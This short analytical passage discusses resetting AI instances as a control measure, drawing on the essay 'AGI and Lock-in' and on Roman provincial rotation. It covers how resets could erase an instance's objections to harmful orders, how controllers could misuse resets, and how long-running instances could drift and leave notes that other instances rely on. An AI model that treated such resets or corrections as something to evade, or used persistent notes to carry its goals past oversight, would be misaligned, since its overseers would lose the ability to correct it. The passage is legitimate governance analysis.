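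A reset would bring an AI system back to almost any goal equally well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's examples of goals include ensuring that people decide things democratically, enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, requiring reverence for a particular religion, and always doing what a particular group would have wanted.

A reset would also erase what an instance had learned about the harm its orders were doing. A magistrate who saw a tax ruin his county could protest to his superiors, and he would remember the county after they moved him. An instance that came to the same conclusion would lose it at the next reset unless someone kept a record of it. People with bad aims could use resets to discard such objections and describe this as removing drift.

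No one resets the people who control the reset schedule, just as no one rotated the emperor. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that having one central authority interpret an institution's goals creates a single point of failure. It suggests using several interpreters, who would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on an interpretation. If these interpreters were independent people, this might also make it harder for one of them to change the goals unnoticed.

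The people in charge would also decide on exceptions. They would be most reluctant to reset the instance that had worked longest on an important project, because it would know the most and be the hardest to replace. Rome left Caesar in Gaul for similar reasons. That instance would also have had the most time to drift and to write notes that other instances rely on.
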